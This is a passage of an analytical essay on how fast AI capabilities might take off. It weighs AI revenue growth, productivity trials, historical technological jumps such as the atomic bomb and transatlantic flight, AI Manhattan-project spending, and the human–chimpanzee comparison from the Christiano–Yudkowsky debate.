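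The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* that Anthropic includes sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But the difference is far too small to change the conclusion. Customers are paying tens of billions of dollars a year for AI that can't do everything a person can, so AI, unlike half a word processor, is useful before it is complete.

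Anthropic's growth offers an answer to Yudkowsky's challenge. Its *run rate*, the revenue it would earn in a year if recent sales continued, was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). It was above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A company filing put it at about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The AI that Anthropic was selling in January thus earned about a ninth as much as the AI it was selling nine or ten months later, which makes it a precursor with roughly a tenth of the success.

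This growth is much steeper than the yearly doubling Christiano expected near the human level. His 2021 guess about OpenAI's Codex implied income of at most about $320 million a year by 2026. Neither comparison is exact, because Codex is one product and Anthropic has gained customers faster than the industry as a whole. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a fairer measure, and it has grown about fivefold from a year earlier, when OpenAI's quarterly revenue was about $3.8 billion and Anthropic's was somewhat over $1 billion. Some of that growth comes from better AI and some from people adopting AI that already existed.

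Sales can also exaggerate the value of a product if the seller is losing money on it. 凤凰网 reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI in the quarter, and its figures imply that the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. However, those costs include developing models that customers aren't using yet. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that Anthropic told investors it made an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs, in the same quarter. Its prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside the $16.3 billion in revenue, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The losses make it hard to say whether the industry will repay its investors, but customers still find the present systems worth buying.

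### Whether it makes people more productive

Customers can be wrong about how much a product helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

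The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had cut their time by about 20%. They knew their projects very well and could do the work easily themselves, so explaining a task to an AI and checking the result may have taken more time than the AI saved. We can't tell from the trial how AI affects people doing unfamiliar work. But the programmers' mistaken estimates are a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

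METR began another trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable estimate from it. According to METR (2026), the main problem was that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and doesn't help the other half, the average saving is 20%. But if everyone it helps refuses to take part, the trial will measure no saving.

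METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The refusals also suggest that programmers value the tools, although the programmers in the first trial valued them too.

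AI can also fail to help beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and gave some of them, chosen at random, access to AI models from mid-2025. Access made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Advice may not help much when the hard part is carrying it out by hand.

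Both completed trials show that an AI can be impressive and popular before it makes people measurably more productive, which weakens the case for using sales as a measure of impact. The trials used AI from 2025, and the systems on sale in late 2026 are considerably better, so the results don't show that present AI is useless.

### Effects on the wider economy

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and its sales to businesses doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to 凤凰网. But these figures don't show how much work people do with AI. A company that buys subscriptions for its whole staff pays the same whether they use them every hour or once a month.

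Even real gains could be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose 15% of employees use AI daily and get 10% more done, while everyone else gains nothing. Total output would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

Building data centres for AI can also raise GDP. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. But such spending is weak evidence for Christiano's premise, because companies might build just as much if today's AI were useless and they only hoped for something better.

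An effect as large as Christiano's premise requires would be much easier to detect. If AI let half of all employees get twice as much done, total output would rise by about 50%.

### Nearly as large an effect as AGI

Weaker AI is now clearly worth deploying, but that doesn't do much to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal ten years later without any AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised, because people could build useful things wherever an AI could practise against itself or learn from huge collections of data. He imagined AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. So he can accept the present sales figures without changing his mind about how AGI will arrive.

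Christiano's premise is the much stronger claim that AI slightly weaker than AGI would have *nearly as large* an effect. In the same conversation, he pictured AI revenues probably reaching trillions of dollars before the most powerful systems appeared, with Google and its peers growing from a few percent of the American economy to perhaps 10–20%. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. Revenues of that size would be much better evidence against his view than the revenues so far.

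At the latest run rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn about $130 billion a year. That is only about an eighth of a trillion dollars, though it leaves out Google and many others. The two companies' combined annual sales would pass a trillion dollars in about fifteen months if they kept growing fivefold a year, or in about three years if they only doubled each year.

How much this shortfall counts against Christiano depends on when AGI arrives. If it is ten years away, present AI is a distant precursor, and he never claimed that distant precursors would transform the world. But if AGI arrives in 2028, his estimate that AI's impact doubles in about a year near the human level implies that AI in 2026 should already have about a quarter of AGI's effect. Because AGI could do nearly all intellectual work, a quarter of its effect should be obvious throughout the economy, not only in AI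 companies' sales. If AGI came that early without such effects beforehand, it would be strong evidence that the last improvements matter much more than he thought.

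## Testing whether investment smooths out thresholds

The last improvements before AGI could matter far more than earlier ones if they carried AI across a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year but change islanders' lives in the year one can first reach the next island. It accepted that steady technical progress might bring a sudden gain in value, but argued that people who see a large gain ahead will spend heavily to reach it early, and that the extra cost will offset much of the gain.

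Its main example supposes that a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second than at just under, and that existing guns reach only 100. A maker can charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so it is worth building as soon as it costs slightly less than a hundred ordinary guns. The top bullet speed then jumps fivefold, but buyers get hardly any more value per dollar.

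To see how this plays out over time, say an ordinary gun costs $1,000 and the cost of building a fast one halves every year:

| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Speed of the best gun worth buying | Usefulness per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | 100 m/s | 1 |
| 1 | $200,000 | 100 m/s | 1 |
| 2 | $100,000 | 500 m/s | 1 |
| 3 | $50,000 | 500 m/s | 2 |
| 4 | $25,000 | 500 m/s | 4 |
| 5 | $12,500 | 500 m/s | 8 |

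Usefulness per dollar never jumps, though it goes from constant to doubling every year. But if nobody thinks of the fast gun until year 5, usefulness per dollar rises eightfold at once. So investment smooths out the threshold only if people notice the opportunity at about the time it becomes worth taking.

Whether an army suddenly becomes much stronger also depends on its budget. If it spends the same as before, it is no stronger in year 2, because it gets one fast gun in place of a hundred slow ones. It becomes much stronger only if it also spends much more, and the prospect of crossing a threshold is a good reason to do that.

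AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and didn't know how well the evidence supported it. Grace's later finding that secondary features of a technology jump more often than its overall performance gives it a little support. But she left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them, and the argument depends on that.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano made a similar argument about training AI. Whoever trains the first AGI will have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies, but he thought somebody else would have trained a slightly worse system first. He argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth it for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because that investor would have earned "6 months of absurd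 profits". Similarly, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage and used it to take the latecomer's resources.

Suppose a dollar buys twice as much effective compute every six months. An AI built six months earlier for half the money then gets a quarter as much compute, which puts it two doublings behind. The Open Philanthropy report estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute, or a little over 13 doublings. If abilities arrive evenly across those doublings, the cheaper AI can do about 88% of the tasks. If an important ability arrives only in the last two doublings, the cheaper AI may be worth much less.

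Christiano's argument depends on several conditions:

- **Foresight.** Investors have to know roughly what the smaller sum would buy.
- **Capital.** They have to be able to raise it.
- **Close competition.** If the leader is years ahead and keeps its work secret, nobody else can sell the cheaper version first.
- **Returns that scale with spending.** Half the money has to buy something useful, even if it is less than half as good.

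Yudkowsky doubted that investors would have such foresight. He pointed out that even financial markets often react late, though far more people can trade shares than can build an AI laboratory. In 2021 he had read about the Chinese property company Evergrande's troubles several weeks before share prices fell sharply. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had drifted down 2.5% over the two weeks before its final fall of 1.5%. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings in shares more closely tied to Evergrande.

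He also thought the investment might come only after the threshold, because a slightly worse AI might not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to commit fully. This objection was stronger when AI was a small business. Boards have since committed enormous sums to AI that falls well short of AGI, so they evidently don't need to see the final result before investing.

His main reply was that the argument works only if one has ruled out every other source of a jump, such as an AI that starts to improve itself. He accepted that a company might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, but he didn't think this would help anyone. The AI that ends the world would be one that had improved itself, and the AI of six months earlier wouldn't have been 95% of the way through that process. Developers might also hold back an intermediate system, because demonstrating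 it would attract unwelcome attention without making anybody safe.

This reply is right that the argument has a limit, since investors can buy a weaker system early only if one can be built. But Yudkowsky's concession about translation also matters, because Christiano's argument depends on weaker AI being profitable, and profits from one product make it easier to pay for the next.

### The atomic bomb

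Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that he would be "pretty persuaded" of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be discontinuous.

In about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress, and at more than 3,000 years on the other trends it tried. Explosive power per dollar looks very different. These are its estimates, mostly in 2014 dollars:

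| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, sharing the whole project's cost among the first nine | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 modern weapons | $400 |

The figures are rough. The cost of one more early bomb comes from a pilot who told an admiral before take-off that the bomb on board had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not casings or most of the cost of delivery. At ten tons a trip, a bomber would have to fly 2,000 times to match the explosive power of one 20-kiloton bomb. But a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on one spot. The table shows no clear gain in value per dollar in 1945, but it doesn't rule one out.

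Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argued that physics helps explain why there was no feeble atomic bomb first. Uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so a bomb can waste nearly all of it and still be thousands of times as powerful. But this energy advantage alone doesn't guarantee a jump. Cars with jet engines could in principle go much faster than others, but the first ones to take the lead were only a little faster. A nuclear explosion, however, also needs a *critical mass*, enough material to keep the chain reaction going. Grace argued that even if people had spent small sums on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have had no bombs at all and then very powerful ones.

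Gwern objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had the force of only about ten tons of TNT, and a bomb made from lower-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. A reply under the same post asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in the 1940s. It probably wouldn't have been, since even a weak bomb needs a critical mass, and about 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on factories and fissile material. Nuclear weapons therefore lacked the cheaper, earlier version that Christiano described.

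The Manhattan Project was expensive but affordable. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put its cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years. In the peak year it took 1% of federal spending, or 0.4% of GDP. Grace guessed that America could have built the bomb for much less, but kept paying more to get it sooner, until the bomb was no better value than older weapons. About half the cost came from trying several ways of enriching uranium at once, and other countries' later projects were much cheaper.

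If that guess is right, investment did absorb the gain, as AI Impacts expected, but partly by accident. Physicists did not think a bomb was feasible until around 1939, when it was already well worth building. This is like thinking of the fast gun in year 5 rather than year 2. A government in a hurry to win a war then spent enough to use up the advantage. In peacetime, the same late discovery might have led to a slower and cheaper project, followed by a large jump in value per dollar.

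Christiano found the example more reassuring. He thought a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made nuclear weapons significantly better value than conventional ones, though not absurdly so. He considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. But the expense of the bombs did not make Japan any safer in 1945. Smooth value per dollar is much more useful to a buyer choosing between weapons than to someone whose rival can afford the new one.

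### Oceans

According to AI Impacts, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, were jumps of about 351 and 500 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Both jumps happened because planes and rockets had been getting faster for years but couldn't set a record until they had enough range to make the crossing.

The first transatlantic flight was a well-known goal. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for it, suspended the contest during the First World War, and had many competitors as soon as the war ended. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in a modified bomber after about 16 hours in the air. To avoid a jump in crossing speed, a plane no faster than a liner would have had to make the crossing in about 1909, the year Louis Blériot first flew the English Channel. More investment might have brought the flight forward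 by a few years, but it couldn't have given the planes of 1909 enough range to cross the Atlantic.

The jump in value was much smaller than the jump in speed. Alcock and Brown's plane had no room for paying passengers, and scheduled passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began only in 1939. A measure of useful transport would have shown improvement over the two decades between their flight and that service.

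The intercontinental ballistic missile left even less room for a gradual approach. It cut the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record of Atlantic crossings had averaged 288 knots, while a ballistic missile needs about 7,000. Nobody could have funded a slow intercontinental missile first, so foresight couldn't have made the jump smaller, even though it was predictable. Shorter-range rockets did come first, so anyone tracking rockets rather than Atlantic crossings would have had years of warning.

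The transatlantic telegraph raises more doubt about whether investors reliably race towards valuable thresholds. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858. The next working cable took another eight years, and Grace found that most of the delay came from a lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts and kept raising money for them. His persistence may have brought the cable forward by years, and it wouldn't have mattered so much if other investors had been racing to fund one.

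Investors can also pay for a jump that isn't worth having. The *Great Eastern*, the ship that laid the second cable, was meant to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough of them, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it.

AI progress looks easier to smooth than progress in atomic bombs or missiles, because developers can train a model at almost any size and customers already pay for the weaker ones. But some abilities may still have to reach a minimum level before they are useful, just as the missile had to reach 7,000 knots. Running a company unsupervised for a year might be one such ability. If so, investment would smooth total income from AI without preventing a jump in that ability.

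### Whether AI spending could jump

Investment can smooth progress only if it grows fairly smoothly itself. AlphaGo's progress came partly from a jump in spending. Christiano told Yudkowsky that this fitted his view, because it is easier to improve something that people have spent little on. He expected spending on AI to grow until it was limited mainly by the supply of skilled people, which would leave much less room for a newcomer to outspend everyone.

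A government might still try to cause a jump with sudden spending. In a 2020 forum discussion of Sempere's survey, one participant recalled that such spending had caused several of the historical jumps, and didn't remember the researcher Ajeya Cotra checking in her recent forecast whether anyone was secretly running a Manhattan Project for AI. Another participant replied that a large jump looked infeasible. In this participant's example, a secret American project that was about to finish after five years would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost $100 million each. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing slightly more than tenfold a year, so the project would be slightly under four years ahead.

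The four-year figure depends on using the trend in computing power rather than cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes ln 10,000 / ln 2.4, or about 10.5 years. Measured against the cost trend, the imaginary project would have been a substantial discontinuity even by AI Impacts' standard.

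Ordinary spending has been catching up since. If $100 million grows 2.4-fold a year for six years, it becomes about $19 billion, and a trillion dollars is only about 52 times that. Even this ratio overstates the secret project's lead, because its trillion would pay for buildings, staff and experiments as well as one training run. A fairer comparison is with everything a leading company spends. OpenAI's reported revenue and loss imply that it spent about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $84 billion a year at that rate, while the secret project would spend $200 billion a year.

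| Comparison for the $1 trillion project | How many times larger | Assumed yearly growth | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest projects of 2020, by computing power | 10,000 | Just over 10-fold | Slightly under 4 |
| Largest projects of 2020, by cost | 10,000 | 2.4-fold | 10.5 |
| Cost of a training run in 2026, extrapolated from 2020 | 52 | 2.4-fold | 4.5 |
| OpenAI's total spending in 2026, year for year | 2.4 | 2.4-fold | 1 |

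The third figure is the least certain. If the largest run now costs only $1 billion, the lead grows to nearly eight years. The last figure assumes that company spending grows as fast as training costs have.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* instead bases its budget on past projects' shares of GDP. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme about $244 billion. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a training run with nearly 6,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that this run would happen only around two years earlier than it otherwise would, because companies were already scaling up so quickly.

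Companies have less room for a sudden increase of their own. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can't multiply their spending by ten without an enormous amount of outside money. But if they reach their limit and their spending grows more slowly, a government project would stand out more. A tenfold increase equals 2.6 years of growth when spending rises 2.4-fold a year, but nearly nine years at 30% a year.

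A company could also make a jump without spending anything extra, by moving computers from other work to a single training run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. If such a company raised the share it used for one run from 5% to 50%, the run would be ten times larger, an increase equal to almost two years of growth in its computing power. Outsiders might see no change in its spending. At Christiano's rate of one doubling in impact a year, the new AI could have nearly four times the impact of the previous one, and the world would miss most of the two years of intermediate systems that he expected to serve as a warning.

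## Weighing the comparison between humans and chimpanzees

A company can profit from weaker AI on the way to AGI only if that AI is useful. The most cited reason to doubt that it would be is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species had a common ancestor around six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and their brains have much the same structure. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees use stone hammers and stripped twigs. If a chimpanzee counts as a slightly worse human, then a small deficit is enough to make it useless for nearly all engineering work. Christiano accepted that if AI just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee in this respect, takeoff would probably be fast.

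A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's 28 billion. If brain size explains most of the difference in what the two species have achieved, tripling an AI's computing power might transform what it can do. Around 2020, when the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, developers would have needed less than six months to triple it.

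Brain size can't be the whole explanation, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human. However, nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. AI Impacts added that hardware would cause a jump in AI capability only if its large benefit appeared suddenly, perhaps because of a new algorithm.

AI Impacts noted that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among humans, and that differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as producing new theories in physics. But von Neumann's ordinary-sized brain suggests that small differences in something other than size can matter a great deal. Christiano admitted that his answer to the chimpanzee argument was a bit weaker for differences among humans, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees.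 He based his comparison of von Neumann with a faster car on running, where someone four standard deviations above average would be roughly 50% faster than an ordinary runner.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that natural selection favoured traits that helped chimpanzees survive and have offspring, and these overlap only a little with the abilities in technology and science that made humans powerful. Selection also doesn't favour a trait because it will benefit distant descendants. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains enormously. Simple improvements could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once conditions changed and such abilities began to help individuals survive and reproduce, they could improve quickly.

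AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. AI Impacts pointed out that someone selecting for human-like success could produce a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain and somewhat worse versions of human abilities. Christiano likewise expected AI at the chimpanzee's stage to look nothing like a chimpanzee. Customers now pay tens of billions of dollars for AI short of AGI, which fits this part of his answer well.

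He also argued that we can learn only so much about intelligence from the chimpanzee case. Suppose that evolution, because it was selecting for other things, had a probability *q* of producing a jump like the human one even if there is nothing unusually abrupt about intelligence. The jump is then at most 1/*q* times as likely if intelligence is abrupt. If *q* is 50%, the human case can at most double the odds of a jump in AI, raising a 30% probability to 46%. If *q* is 10%, it can raise that 30% to at most 81%.

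So a lot depends on how plausible Christiano's story was before anyone used it to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away a few awkward facts often don't deserve a high prior probability.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees were useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ape's ancestors had to deal with. Humans can build one with brains that evolution selected for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting one another.

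Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many in the time available. Yudkowsky concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in a huge number of new areas at once. This would be true whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

He conceded that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. He also thought GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", covering many subjects without a chimpanzee's depth. But he thought Christiano had shown only that AI development would differ from evolution, and had then assumed smooth progress by default.

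The point that a small change can have wide effects is a good reply to anyone who thinks Christiano has completely explained away the human case, but it gives less support to a prediction that AI will jump in capability. We can't infer from it how capable AI will be when developers find such a change, or what weaker AI will already have done by then.

The comparison also leaves out the species between the common ancestor and modern humans, because they are extinct. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) describes the tools these species left behind. The last column of the table below scales six million years down to ten years, and the last two rows use the usual dates for farming and industry.

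| Years ago | What people or their relatives were making | Time left if the whole period lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Basic stone flakes for butchering | 4 years |
| 1.8 million | Hand axes | 3 years |
| 300,000 | Wooden spears, dwellings with hearths | 6 months |
| 40,000 | Needles, drills, ornaments, elaborate shelters | 24 days |
| 10,000 | Farms | 6 days |
| 250 | Steam-powered factories | Less than 4 hours |

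Modern humans had many precursors. *Homo erectus*, which made hand axes, also hunted, used fire and spread beyond Africa. But anyone waiting for a creature with a tenth of modern humanity's power would have had almost no warning. The table supports Christiano's view that weaker versions come first, but also Yudkowsky's view that they don't have nearly as large an effect.

### Culture and individual intelligence

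The changes in the last few rows happened much too fast for the brain to have evolved a new design each time. AI Impacts suggested that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to superior group intelligence, which language and similar innovations made possible. A person without anyone else's knowledge would not get far towards building a power station.

Some evidence supports this. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, a team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello gave a set of mental tests to 105 children, 106 adult chimpanzees and 32 adult orangutans. The children did better only at learning from others. Adult humans would have done far better, but they would also have had years of other people's knowledge to draw on.

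In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a more detailed argument about culture. Nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as through evolution. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the jump came when culture removed the bottleneck on passing knowledge between generations.

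Pope argues that AI training has no bottleneck of that size. Developers put most of their computing power into a few large models, rather than briefly training billions of models and deleting them before making one small improvement to the design. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance if AI takes over AI research, but he doesn't think human evolution is evidence for it.

His numbers are only illustrative, because an update in a brain and a step of natural selection aren't comparable units. There may also be a smaller bottleneck in how people use AI, since much of what a model works out during a conversation is lost unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it. If millions of copies could reliably learn from one another's work, AI might improve much faster. But unlike evolution, developers can see this opportunity and have good reason to pursue it.

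### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thought it depended on a yes to each of two questions:

- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? He gave this 50%.
- Will humans continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AI? He gave this 30%.

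Ngo thought chimpanzees were already fairly good at general mental skills, such as memory, and at social skills, such as reading emotions. They lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. He considered three possible reasons for this lack and stressed that his probabilities were very rough.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason | What it suggests about AI |
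|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's answer is right |
| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Some abilities may arrive quickly once others are in place |

The second reason comes closest to Christiano's. Speech is useful only if someone else can understand it, and an animal that shares knowledge may get nothing back. Suppose teaching reduces an animal's expected offspring by 1% and gives five companions 2% more each. The group gains, but if the companions are unrelated, the teacher's genes lose out. If they are its siblings, who share half its genes, the benefit to those genes is half of 10%, or 5%, which outweighs the 1% loss. Ngo thought that culture could have begun within families in this way, as other altruistic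 behaviour did, so it was hard to see why selection would not have favoured it. He still gave this reason 45%, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers had neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticized them. He also doubted that developers select for usefulness. They might train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3. Christiano had accepted that abilities can appear suddenly in this way within a single training process, but he didn't think it happened to the field as a whole. Ngo expected it to become a bigger problem as AI became more general.

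### How copying could create a threshold

Ngo supported his first reason with an example in which one animal teaches a skill to a second, which teaches it to a third, and so on. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *f*, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − *f*).

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
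| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only about a tenth. A skill that lasts longer gives animals more chances to improve it or combine it with another.

Ngo's example draws on a simulation by Lewis and Laland. Each run had 5,000 events, and in each event a group invented a basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Little or no culture built up when at least half the events were losses. When the share of losses fell from 50% to 40%, the number and complexity of skills rose sharply.

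Arithmetic explains much of this threshold. Each event adds or removes one skill, so if 40% of events are losses, the net gain is 20 skills per 100 events, or about 1,000 over the whole run. At 50%, gains and losses cancel out. The simulation shows how a small improvement in copying could have had a huge effect, but it can't show that this happened to our ancestors because, as Lewis and Laland noted, nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

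A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Each skill might therefore have its own threshold, and the number of teachable skills could grow gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point, but expected that accuracy would matter more when some skills depend on others.

A further simulation, in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, suggests why evolution might have been slow to cross such a threshold. When the simulated animals already relied widely on social learning, both social learning and large brains evolved under many conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When the animals began by learning mostly alone, copying had to be nearly perfect. This fits earlier models with a *fitness valley*, in which animals that rely on copying a little more are worse off, but those that rely on it a lot more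 are better off. Natural selection has trouble crossing a valley because it works against changes that are harmful now, even if they would lead to later gains. AI companies can accept losses now for later gains, and some are losing billions of dollars doing so. But if AI had to cross a similar valley, its weaker versions wouldn't be useful in the meantime, contrary to Christiano's premise.

### How far Ngo's doubts go

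Another commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities. If Christiano's answer depends on a yes to both questions, it has only a 15% chance (50% × 30%) of being right. The commenter asked why Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff.

The multiplication assumes that the questions are independent, but Ngo said they were closely tied. With the same two probabilities, the chance that both answers are yes could be anywhere from zero to 30%. The 85% also applies to Christiano's answer rather than to his conclusion. Ngo described his post as the fourth level of an argument: someone claims that AI will improve itself very fast, the human case supports the claim, selection pressure undermines that support, and Ngo's doubts undermine the point about selection. At each level, he became less sure that the debate was still about the right thing.

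Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thought the second question missed the point. Christiano's answer requires humans to select for something different from what evolution selected for, not to be better at finding improvements. Even if developers were as blind as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He compared evolution to himself studying physics for years and then quickly learning abstract algebra because he needed it. His algebra ability would jump, but only because he hadn't been trying to learn it before. Shah added that cleverer researchers might cause more jumps, since they can find deeper insights, as researchers did with nuclear weapons.

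Ngo replied that culture eventually helps animals reproduce, so one can equally well say that evolution selects for reproduction but does it badly. To clarify the disagreement, he imagined people breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than human history was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

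Shah's objection seems right about what Christiano's answer requires, but that answer then depends on whether partly developed culture is useful. If it does little for anyone, selecting for usefulness won't reward it. Developers would have to select for signs of culture before it became useful, which they can do only if they know what to look for.

### Culture in other animals

Since 2020, biologists have found more of the beginnings of human-like culture in other species. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) described a puzzle box that bees could open only by pushing one tab, which gave no reward, and then another. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. But 5 of 15 bees learned to open the box from a trained companion in at most 13 hours. *Chimpanzees use social information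 to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result. Two groups of chimpanzees, with 66 members in all, failed for three months to open a different box. After researchers taught one animal in each group, 14 others learned.

Some animal traditions also improve. Bridges and colleagues mention Japanese macaques that began by rinsing sweet potatoes in fresh water and within a decade were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. Researchers still dispute whether such cases amount to cumulative culture. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues that animal traditions generally don't improve or become more complex.

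These findings make Ngo's third reason less likely, at least for copying, since even a bee can learn from others what it couldn't discover alone. They also cast doubt on accurate transmission as the explanation for human success. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) concluded that neither accurate transmission nor cumulative change is unique to humans. They consider human culture unique because it never has to stop developing. Morgan told SciTechDaily that animal cultures run into constraints that halt their development.

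If that is right, the human case shows the risk of judging a system by its early progress. Two cultures can make the same first ten improvements at the same speed, even if one then stops and the other eventually builds power stations. The culture that stops would count as a precursor of the other by almost any test available at the time, but it would have almost none of the other's effect.

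## Judging whether one missing insight could produce general AI

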